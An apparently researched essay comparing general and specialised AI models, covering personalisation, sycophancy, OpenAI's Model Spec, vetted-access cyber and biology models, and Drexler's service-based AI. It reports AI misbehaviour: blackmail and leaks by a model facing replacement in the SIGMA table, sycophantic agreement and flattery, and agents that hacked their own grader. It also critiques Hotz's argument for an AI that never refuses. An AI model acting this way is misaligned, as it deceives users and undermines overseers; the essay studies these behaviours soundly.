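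A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed amino acid sequences that would fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). The number of successes per target ranged from one to 18.

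凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 19% success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because they depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates first and what they count as binding. OpenAI also ran computer tests. The table combines results from Infobae with two from another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. "Internal" means an unreleased OpenAI research model. The last row uses a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match.

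| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required feature | Internal: 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | Internal: 18.9% | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | GPT-6.2: about 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Predict a whole protein's shape from its sequence | Internal: 0.38 | ESMFold2: 0.93 |

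The general models matched or beat the specialised ones on three of these tasks but did much worse on the fourth, the one AlphaFold is known for. On the first task, only the newer internal model clearly beat RFdiffusion, while the released GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it.

Other general models have also caught up with specialised ones on some protein tasks. In early November, the researcher Xinming Tu tested how well models could predict the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised models trained on large collections of such sequences. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a *Nature* report, describes the test and adds that some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data. In OpenAI's experiments, though, the model proposed two sequences for the same new shape, and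 both showed signs of binding even though they differed in 44 places.

Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, still thinks specialised systems are necessary for key stages. The experiment therefore supports a division of labour between general and specialised models. It isn't evidence that general models make specialists unnecessary or that a specialist has to run the whole job.

Apart from accuracy, the result most relevant to users' intentions is that researchers could tell the general model what they wanted. OpenAI points out that each specialised biology model accepts particular kinds of input, and that giving it a new kind usually means changing the software or training it further. With the general model, researchers who already knew which two atoms formed a bond put that in the prompt and asked how the rest of the molecule would fit. They could also specify how many coils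 or strands a new protein should contain, and the internal model followed that almost perfectly.

If a specialised model can't accept one of the user's requirements as input, it will solve a slightly different problem from the user's, however accurate it is. This matters less for tasks like structure prediction, where the user usually has nothing to add to the standard input, than for protein design, where researchers have reasons for preferring one protein over another and may discover new reasons partway through.

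### Size and training on people's preferences

A model with broad knowledge won't necessarily use it to help the user. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so it might respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fixed much of this with InstructGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked models' answers. The researchers then trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning.

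People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Fitting a model to its users and making it larger are therefore separate ways to improve it, and in this case the first helped more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

The small InstructGPT model had broad pretraining, and the requests ranged from brainstorming to summarising. It therefore wasn't specialised by subject or task, although people sometimes cite its results in support of small specialised models. Size still helped when the training was the same. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

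Later work found a drawback to size, with Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reporting in 2022 that larger models more often repeated a user's political and philosophical views back to them. A model that is better at guessing who its user is can use that guess to flatter them.

A model's knowledge can even interfere with following an explicit instruction. In 2023, Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. In one, the model had to finish a famous saying with an unusual ending, and larger models more often wrote the familiar ending. But when Jason Wei and colleagues tried the tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing power, performance kept falling with size on only four, and it eventually recovered on most of the others.

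By 2026, a mid-sized model could follow explicit instructions most of the time. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 3.6-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters, on requests whose conditions a program can check. It met every condition in 91.5% of the requests, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better on requests like these. The test didn't cover conditions that users leave out, and Caldwell and colleagues' work with security agents suggests that more capable models aren't always better at respecting even the limits that users do state.

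### Teaching a general model broad principles

If a general model already has the knowledge to recognise unstated conditions, a developer can try to teach it what to do about them. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

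OpenAI's new Model Spec warns against following instructions only literally, because a model that does so is least useful in cases its user didn't anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", since this takes the decision away from the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's recommendation that a model instead consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or a chance to reflect, then raise those points without acting as if the user had already decided.

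Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets them correct it. Similarly, with the designer's contract, the model would draft the document, mention that it has assumed flexible hours, and explain what would change if the hours were fixed. It wouldn't turn the agreement into an employment contract without saying so.

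In another of the Spec's examples, a user asks a model to order chicken pad Thai for under $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant, mention the allergy to the user and ask whether to add a note to the order. Ignoring the allergy is wrong, and so is telling the restaurant without asking, because the user never told the model about it.

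thezvi finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and a kitchen that serves it may contaminate other dishes. His objection is a good illustration of why breadth matters. Neither the request nor the email mentions what is in pad Thai. A model needs to know a little about Thai food to see that a polite note might not be enough, and that the user may have forgotten or may be ordering for someone else.

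In March, when it explained an earlier version, OpenAI said why it writes all this down even if a capable model could work it out. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but it doesn't settle how a model should trade off competing values, and people need a public text to argue about. This limits the case for broad knowledge. Such knowledge can help a model recognise that a competition ban might offend the designer, but the owner still has to choose between the friendship and the protection.

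The Spec is also more a target than a description of how OpenAI's models behave now. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and it is exploring new ways to train them on it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

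SIGMA, a training method from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, offers some evidence that principles can carry over to new situations. Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen 3.6-27B and a document of principles adapted mainly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The model then wrote its own training material, which consisted of pairs of nearly identical dilemmas that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether an agent had proper authorisation, and a checklist for judging answers to each. It also checked the dilemmas and rewrote any that were too easy or inconsistent with the principles, which produced a set of 14,274.

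The researchers trained the model on them in two ways. In the first, the model wrote 16 answers to each dilemma with the principles in view. It discarded any that broke a principle, and learned to reproduce the remaining answer that did best on the checklist. In the second, it learned by reinforcement learning from the reward

$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} \times R_{\text{spec}},$$

where $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of the checklist that an answer satisfies and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the share of the document's eight sections that it respects. An answer that meets four of five checks and seven of eight sections earns $0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.7$. The same model did the judging.

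| | Original | Trained on its best answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful agent tasks carried out (score out of 100) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Similar harmless tasks carried out (score out of 100) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Blackmail, leaks and other unethical acts when facing replacement | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Correct answer after the user pushes back | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
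| Every explicit instruction followed | 91.5% | 92.1% | 88.4% |

The fall in unethical acts is striking because the model was trained on single written answers but tested on managing a company's email over many steps. Zhang and colleagues note that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could inflate the improvement. The method also reinforces the model's own interpretation of the principles, including any mistakes in it.

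These results are mostly about safety. The last two rows come closest to measuring how well a model serves its user, and they hardly improved. Performance on following explicit instructions fell by about three percentage points with reinforcement learning. The paired dilemmas do train a model to notice that one fact changes the right answer, which the contract example requires. But nobody has yet tested whether a model trained this way is better at spotting a relevant fact the user forgot to mention.

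SIGMA also needed specific criteria. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model only for respecting the general principles, its score for carrying out harmful tasks rose to 26.7, worse than before training. The model did well on all the main tests only when they combined the principles with a separate checklist for each dilemma. So the general approach still requires specifying particular tasks, although here the model did that itself.

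The content of the principles also mattered. A version of the document with only safety principles reduced misbehaviour the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. A version with only helpfulness principles did little to stop the model from carrying out harmful tasks. A developer who leaves out principles about helping users can expect a model that is safer but less useful to those users.

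### When users come from several professions

A specialised domain can have very different users, and what makes a good answer may depend on who is asking. *CANDI* (Chakraborty, Eswaramoorthi et al., 2026) studied this in American schools that use the Multi-Tiered System of Supports. In these schools, teams of staff decide which pupils need help with behaviour or mental health, and whether to offer it to the whole school, a small group or one child. Few experts are available to advise these teams.

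Suppose a nurse and a head teacher both ask what to do about a pupil who has stopped eating lunch. The nurse may need to know which symptoms to check, and the head teacher may need to know whom to bring together and when to tell the parents. A general model could probably give either answer, but it can't tell from the question alone which one the user needs.

Chakraborty and colleagues worked with school experts to write 315 questions for seven roles, including nurse, teacher, psychologist and administrator. Ninety were factual, and 225 required the model to apply its knowledge to a case. They gave the models each factual question alone, then with a description of the user's role, and then with both that description and the assistant's overall purpose.

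The models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, gave answers to the factual questions that differed a good deal from the experts'. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, where identical answers score 1, they scored between 0.31 and 0.43 without any context. Describing the role raised the score for all nine models in the comparison, but only by about 0.015 on average. Adding the assistant's purpose then lowered it slightly for seven of them.

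On a second measure, designed to predict how people would rate an answer, six of the nine models instead scored worse once they knew the user's role. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that context about the role and task significantly improves performance, but their results for factual questions hardly support that. Larger models weren't consistently better. With the role described, Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, came slightly closer to the experts than Qwen3 with 32 billion.

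The case questions should depend more on who is asking, and the three models tested on them scored higher with the extra context. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the share of claims supported by the reference answers rose from 76% to 80%. But Qwen, not the school experts, wrote those reference answers. When two models receive the same extra information, their answers may become more alike without becoming more useful to a nurse.

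The study included no leading model from 2026. A much stronger model might make better use of the user's role, but it would still need some way to learn what that role is. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a system that attaches the user's role, the level of support and the relevant policies to every question before it reaches the model. The operator of a school product can do this fairly easily, because it knows the possible roles and can ask users for theirs at sign-in. The operator of a general chatbot has no set list of roles and must rely on people to explain who they are.

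## Adapting a model to one person or group

Most chatbots start from a single model that developers have fitted to the pooled preferences of many people. Personalisation means trying to fit a model's behaviour to one individual's preferences or aims. Asking users for their role, as a school product can, doesn't reveal what a particular nurse or head teacher wants from an answer.

### How models learn from preferences

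Developers usually collect preferences by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. As with InstructGPT, they then train a reward model to predict those choices and use its scores in reinforcement learning. The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, the probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

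$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits people's choices as well as possible.

The formula does not depend on who is choosing. Suppose 60% of users always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. Short answers win 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores them $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than long ones. It would learn the same difference if every user picked the short answer 60% of the time. Short answers would suit everyone fairly well in that second case, but in the first they fail the same 40% of users every time.

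Reinforcement learning can turn this small lead into nearly fixed behaviour. Developers normally penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In this example, the best policy multiplies the original odds of a short answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the model starts with even odds and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so it writes short answers about 98% of the time.

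If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model that always writes short answers satisfies 60% of users. A model that writes short answers at random 60% of the time, to match the population, satisfies only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. A model that guesses each user's preference satisfies the users it guesses correctly, so personalisation helps only if more than 60% of the guesses are right. For a preference this simple, a button marked "short" or "long" would probably work better than any guess.

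The threshold changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an unwanted long answer wastes one minute, while an unwanted short one leads to five minutes of further questions. Always writing short answers then wastes two minutes per user on average, and always writing long ones wastes 0.6. Short answers are therefore the worse default, even though most users prefer them. A system that guesses each user's preference has to be right about 77% of the time to waste less time than giving everyone long answers. Pairwise choices don't show this because each counts as one vote, however much the person cares.

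### Memory, personal rewards and inferred goals

The cheapest way to personalise a model is to store facts about the user as text and add them to each request. The model's weights stay the same, and a product can let users read and correct the stored facts. But the model may use a stored fact where it isn't relevant, or accept that a fact was stored when it never was. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for excessive personalisation, tests whether an assistant goes along with a user who refers to a made-up memory.

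Stored conversations don't always reveal much about a person. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Two models then tried to infer the students' political views from the conversations. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's understanding at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

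A developer can also train a reward model or an adapter for each user. If each adapter took up 35 megabytes, like the ones Hu and colleagues made for GPT-3, a million users would need 35 terabytes of storage, which a large company could easily afford. Data is a bigger problem, as few people will compare hundreds of answers. One solution is to build each person's reward from shared parts:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y).$$

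The shared scores $r_k$ might measure brevity, warmth or technical detail, and the developer can learn them from everyone's choices. Only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are specific to user $u$. In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed a related method, in which a network condenses a few of a person's past choices into a short code that the reward model takes as an extra input.

A few choices can be enough to identify a simple preference. If the users in the example pick their favoured length 80% of the time, one comparison identifies their type with 80% accuracy, and the majority of three comparisons with about 90%. But someone may want short answers about train times and long ones about a diagnosis. A model adapted to them using three comparisons about trains would then discuss the diagnosis too briefly.

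Lam, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Objectives*, try to avoid this problem by inferring what the user currently wants. They argue that a person's long-term aims are hard to anticipate, but that a little recent activity is often enough to show the immediate one. Their browser extension, Poppins, takes a screenshot and prompts a model to infer the user's goals, considering the type of work, how far along it is, its possible audience and how the user would react to help. Each objective has a name, a short description and an importance score from 1 to 10.

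Poppins adds the most important objective to the prompt of a model that generates feedback, simulated experts or designs for small software tools. A second model, given the same objective, chooses the best result. Users can see and edit the objective. One participant was writing a handbook for teaching assistants and had left a comment about clarifying the assistants' role. Without an objective, the model suggested a tool for understanding different courses. With the inferred objective "Enhance TA role description", it suggested a tool that expanded the assistants' responsibilities with concrete examples.

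Lam and colleagues compared this method with the same general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, given the same screenshot and prompt but no objective.

| | 14 participants, 70 screenshots | 205 participants, 410 screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the top objective accurate or very accurate | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Preferred the experts generated with an objective | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Preferred the tool designs | 73.2% | 66.3% |
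| Preferred the feedback | 71.4% | 66.1% |

In the larger study, participants chose their most important goal from three objectives the system had inferred, or wrote their own, and the system worked from that choice. Its win rates therefore measure how it performed after users had a chance to correct its guess. People picked the system's top objective only 42.9% of the time, so showing several guesses seems much safer than acting silently on the first one.

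Almost everyone (97.8%) picked an inferred objective instead of writing their own, but Lam and colleagues point out that writing one takes more effort. In a third study, 17 people used Poppins on their own writing, and one said they had started without any goals and recognised what they needed only when they saw it. A rating given minutes later can't show whether Poppins helped this person form an intention or anchored them to its own suggestion, the danger Jo and colleagues describe.

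The method also takes one to three minutes, and people who were brainstorming or doing simple tasks often preferred the plainer tools the model designed without an objective. Still, it gives a general model a narrow goal for a few minutes, and the model keeps the broad knowledge it needs to understand the work.

### When pleasing users doesn't serve them

People can prefer an answer that is bad for them, so a model that learns from their preferences may become sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

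In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophancy only when the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. They used a language model to grade answers in three public collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

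These gaps are too small to support the simple claim that human raters teach models to flatter, and many came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer that pools preferences therefore has to decide whose preferences to collect and what to ask those people.

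AI judges can introduce the same pressure without any human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised either one of 20 values or its opposite. Copies trained for a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained for its opposite. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 percentage points.

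The researchers chose values likely to cause sycophancy. Among 20 random values, some increased it and others reduced it, so a typical developer might see a smaller effect or none. But the result is a warning for anyone building a supportive companion, because a plausible description of support can reward the model for leaving mistakes uncorrected.

### Whether personalisation increases sycophancy

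Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional person and designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced sycophancy, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. Putting that conversation between the user's own profile and the message cut the total increase to 2.4 points. Models also gave in most to the people with the greatest need for correction. Even without a profile, they agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and 14.0% when the user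 seemed open to it.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that an explicit profile had more influence than other kinds of stored context. But only 5.5% of the sycophancy it recorded came from questions that triggered sycophancy with a quarter or fewer of the profiles. Most cases came from questions that triggered it with most profiles, which suggests that a profile can make a model more agreeable in general, rather than helping it tell a particular person what they want to hear. This does not fit well with the other study, in which a stranger's profile had a weak effect. The difference may arise because Bhattacharjee's team tailored each message to one person.

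The fictional people in these experiments have unusually complete profiles. Jain and colleagues instead used real conversations from their 38 students, and tested models on requests for personal advice, where a sycophantic answer might excuse the user's bad behaviour. When models were given a memory profile drawn from those conversations, agreement sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, it didn't change significantly with a profile but rose by 25% with the conversations themselves. Neither the profile nor the conversations significantly affected GPT-5.1, so a model can apparently use a person's history without becoming more agreeable.

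The effect of personalisation also seems to depend on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with randomly generated user personas. Personalised answers generally offered more emotional validation. But when users asked for advice, models given a persona challenged their assumptions more often, perhaps because the user's traits gave the model grounds for seeing the problem differently. In debates, where the model acted more like a peer, personalisation made it more open to the user's position.

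In a longer test with one Qwen model, Kelley and Riedl had a second copy argue against it for ten rounds. The model abandoned its position significantly more often when the opponent used made-up personal experiences than when it used generic arguments. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since an honest person might also give way to relevant experience. On factual questions, personalisation didn't systematically increase sycophancy.

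These results suggest that developers should aim to adapt the tone, examples and level of detail to the user while keeping the facts and the assessment the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a memory system might leave the profile out when a task calls for correcting the user. But the system would first have to recognise such tasks, and the profile may contain the fact that shows the user is wrong, such as an allergy.

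Sycophancy can also harm people outside the conversation. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested models on disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Jain and colleagues report that the models endorsed, in 42% of cases, behaviour that the forum had judged inappropriate. In related work cited by Kelley and Riedl, Cheng's team found that sycophantic answers made users more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. A user might rate such an answer highly even if it makes them less likely to apologise to the friend they argued with.

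### The dispute over unrestricted obedience

Some people think other people's interests shouldn't limit what a personal AI does for its owner. George Hotz, the programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma, makes this case in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, a July 2026 blog post he wrote as geohot. Under his proposal, "Plan L, for local", the AI would run on its owner's hardware, always work on the owner's behalf and never refuse a request.

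Hotz begins with ordinary examples. Someone choosing a hotel wants the best price, not advice from a company partnered with a booking site. Someone who bought a cheap e-reader with advertisements might ask the AI to remove them, whatever the manufacturer thinks. He then extends the principle to disabling a car's drunk-driving detector, making illegal drugs and covering up a murder. He compares the AI to a gun, which doesn't argue with the person holding it.

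Hotz argues that adults should be free to decide what is good for them, without a large technology company deciding for them. He wants the AI to run locally because a company that hosts a model could get into legal trouble for what its users do, and so will always have a reason to restrict them. He also doubts that intelligence alone is as dangerous as many researchers fear, because doing anything in the physical world is still limited by supply chains, faulty parts and slow factories.

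The hotel example is his strongest, since a company's interests can come before the user's, as with Microsoft's draft code and value leakage. But a model could be free of commercial loyalties and still refuse to help conceal a murder, so the example doesn't justify the rest of his argument. The gun comparison is weaker, because a gun doesn't supply a plan or the skill to carry it out. When a drunk driver disables the detector, other people on the road bear much of the risk without having agreed to it.

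Unlimited obedience may not even serve the owner. A model that carries out every request could still tell its owner unwelcome truths, but one trained on the owner's approval might learn to withhold them. Hotz rejects the idea that anyone else knows what is good for him, but he doesn't say what the AI should do when what its owner wants tonight conflicts with the owner's plans for next year.

Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale argued for personalisation within limits in a 2024 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They share some of Hotz's dissatisfaction. They think a small group of paid raters and a few companies have too much influence over how models behave. Personalisation, they argue, could give people more autonomy and serve those whom majority preferences leave out. But they expect it to increase dependence on AI, intrusive profiling and political polarisation,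 and to make malicious use easier.

They propose three levels of rules. Governments and international bodies would set restrictions that nobody could switch off, such as a ban on help with serious crimes. Companies could add restrictions for their own products, and users could adapt the model as they liked within both sets of restrictions. In Hotz's examples, the first level would probably cover the murder and the drugs, while removing advertisements might depend on the company and the country. This would suit many users, but it wouldn't satisfy Hotz, who objects to both government and corporate control of AI.

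Part of his plan is already possible, since people can download open-weight models and fine-tune them to remove their refusals. Governments can regulate a company that hosts a model far more easily than they can control a copy on someone's own computer. The three levels therefore work best for hosted services, unless developers remove dangerous knowledge before they release the weights.

### Versions for vetted professionals

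Laboratories have begun to let users get fewer refusals by proving who they are. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to be "cyber-permissive", and planned to extend its vetting programme to thousands of individual security professionals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who gets the most sensitive abilities.

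OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for working code that exploits a published software flaw, to check that a repair works. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer ways to find affected systems. The version for verified defenders writes the code but declines to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the code and runs it against the target. OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking third parties' systems.

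Suppose refusing a legitimate request does 1 unit of harm and helping an attacker does 500. If one in 100 people who ask the public model for such code is an attacker, helping does an average of 5 units of harm per request, and refusing does about 1. If vetting reduces the share of attackers to one in 10,000 among professionals, helping does only 0.05 units. On these numbers, the model should refuse the public and help the vetted professionals, even though their requests are identical.

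Versions of a model can differ greatly. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports a test that OpenAI built from higher-risk security requests, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests, while the standard version completed 1.5%. These figures show how much work the standard safeguards deny to professionals, but not how well either version distinguishes an authorised job from a crime.

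Specialising a model doesn't always make it narrower. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and didn't expect it to be much better at security than GPT-5.5. Its biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, involved no additional training. OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* on October 30, 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has exactly the same weights as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. Only the limits on its answers and the conditions of access differ.

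On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risks, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and Astra refused 29.2%. When refusals counted as wrong, GPT-Rosalind-6 also scored higher (78.3%, compared with 63.3%), presumably because it attempted more questions. The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8%, so OpenAI has become more cautious with its vetted biologists as its models have become more capable.

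Fitting safeguards to a known user shifts much of the safety work from the model to vetting the user. Infobae reports that an organisation has to show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and control over who has access. Qualified people must also review the model's results before they inform experiments or publications. For its cyber programme, OpenAI requires protection against phishing, since a stolen account would give an attacker the professional's permissions. The company adds that wider access depends on knowing which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised, which can't be established by verifying the user's name.

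Laboratories also disagree about how many people to admit. In May, OpenAI was opening its middle tier to verified defenders while Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to about 40 organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. A small group is easier to check and monitor, but it leaves out many people with the same harmless purpose. An independent biologist, for example, can't get GPT-Rosalind-6 because OpenAI offers it only to organisations.

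## Systems built from many specialised models

Some jobs, such as designing an aircraft or running a clinic, are too broad for any one specialised model. A company can give such a job to a general-purpose model or divide it among several specialised ones. If it divides the job, each model can still have a clear goal that developers can test it against. But the models have to work together, which creates new ways for the system to fail.

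### Drexler's proposal

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer Eric Drexler planned for AI that could rapidly improve itself before anyone knew how to control it. Developers would first have the AI produce the smallest program that could still learn any subject. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be written down.) The program would leave out stored facts such as vocabulary, which take up a lot of space and are easy to teach again.

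Developers would then teach each copy of this empty learner a single field and keep a record of what it had studied. They would also reset each specialist before every task so that it couldn't gradually learn about the outside world from its work.

Drexler's main example is an engineering system. One specialised model talks and sketches with the user, and another turns the conversation into a formal specification. Others generate designs, test them in simulation and save the best in a catalogue. The whole system can discuss and design an aircraft. But the part that designs it doesn't need to know any human language or anything about politics, so it would have very little relevant knowledge if it tried to manipulate someone.

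In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler relied less on restricting knowledge than he had before, because some narrow tasks need a lot of it. A good translator has to know about psychology, history and chemistry, since people write about all of them. But a translation system's task ends once it has translated the text it was given. Drexler expected training for such a bounded task to discourage any activity that didn't contribute to it.

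In what Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services", general capability would come from the collection of services as a whole. If no existing service could do a job, other services would help people develop one by interpreting the request, proposing designs, and training and testing the result. Drexler expected this approach to be safer, partly because developers could test stable parts separately, and clients could ask for rival proposals and have independent critics look for faults. To deceive people, the parts would have to collude, which is harder when there are many of them with different knowledge and roles, and when any one critic could expose the deception.

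Most of today's specialised products lack the protection that Drexler expected from training, because they are general models confined to narrow jobs.

### Whether the collection becomes an agent

Drexler acknowledged in 2015 that people could combine safe parts into a risky system. He later argued in a report that a collection of agents still needn't behave like a single agent with one goal. For example, suppose three services choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single goal can explain these circular preferences, even though each service's own preferences are consistent.

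This refutes the claim that every collection must act as one agent, but a particular collection still might. A company's specialists often disagree, yet the company can pursue profit in ways few of them would choose alone. Drexler accepts that risky, agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident, and says the conditions for avoiding it need further study.

The OpenAI agents that hacked their own grading system show how agents can encourage each other's misconduct, since their log included a mention of their peers doing the same. But all these agents were working on the same task for the same company, and Drexler lists similar histories and objectives among the conditions that make collusion easier. The incident is therefore a better argument against teams of similar agents than against his more varied collection.

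Another objection is that people will want agents even if the alternative is safe. The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, so a company using an agent can move faster and spend less. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can also choose what to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think.

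Drexler accepts part of this in his report. The AI services he describes can include agents with bounded tasks, and he expects people to let AI make decisions that require speed, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks people will keep the major strategic decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He concedes that agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, pose particularly difficult problems.

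Branwen was right about the demand for agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would write over 20% of public changes on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026. Most coding tasks are bounded, so this is compatible with Drexler's model. But his distinction between fast, small decisions and strategic ones may be hard to maintain. An agent can make hundreds of small choices in an afternoon, and together they may settle a question that its user would have wanted to decide.

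### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

MAI-DxO, Suleyman's example of progress towards a domain-specific superintelligence, looks at first like a small version of Drexler's plan. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe it as an orchestrator, software that in this case runs a panel of five simulated doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
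- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. If it hasn't reached a diagnosis, it debates again with the new information.

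All five doctors are the same language model playing different roles. The headline results come from o3, a general-purpose reasoning model made by OpenAI. Microsoft developed the system mostly with another general model, GPT-4.1, and didn't retrain either model. The method also works with models from other companies and raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

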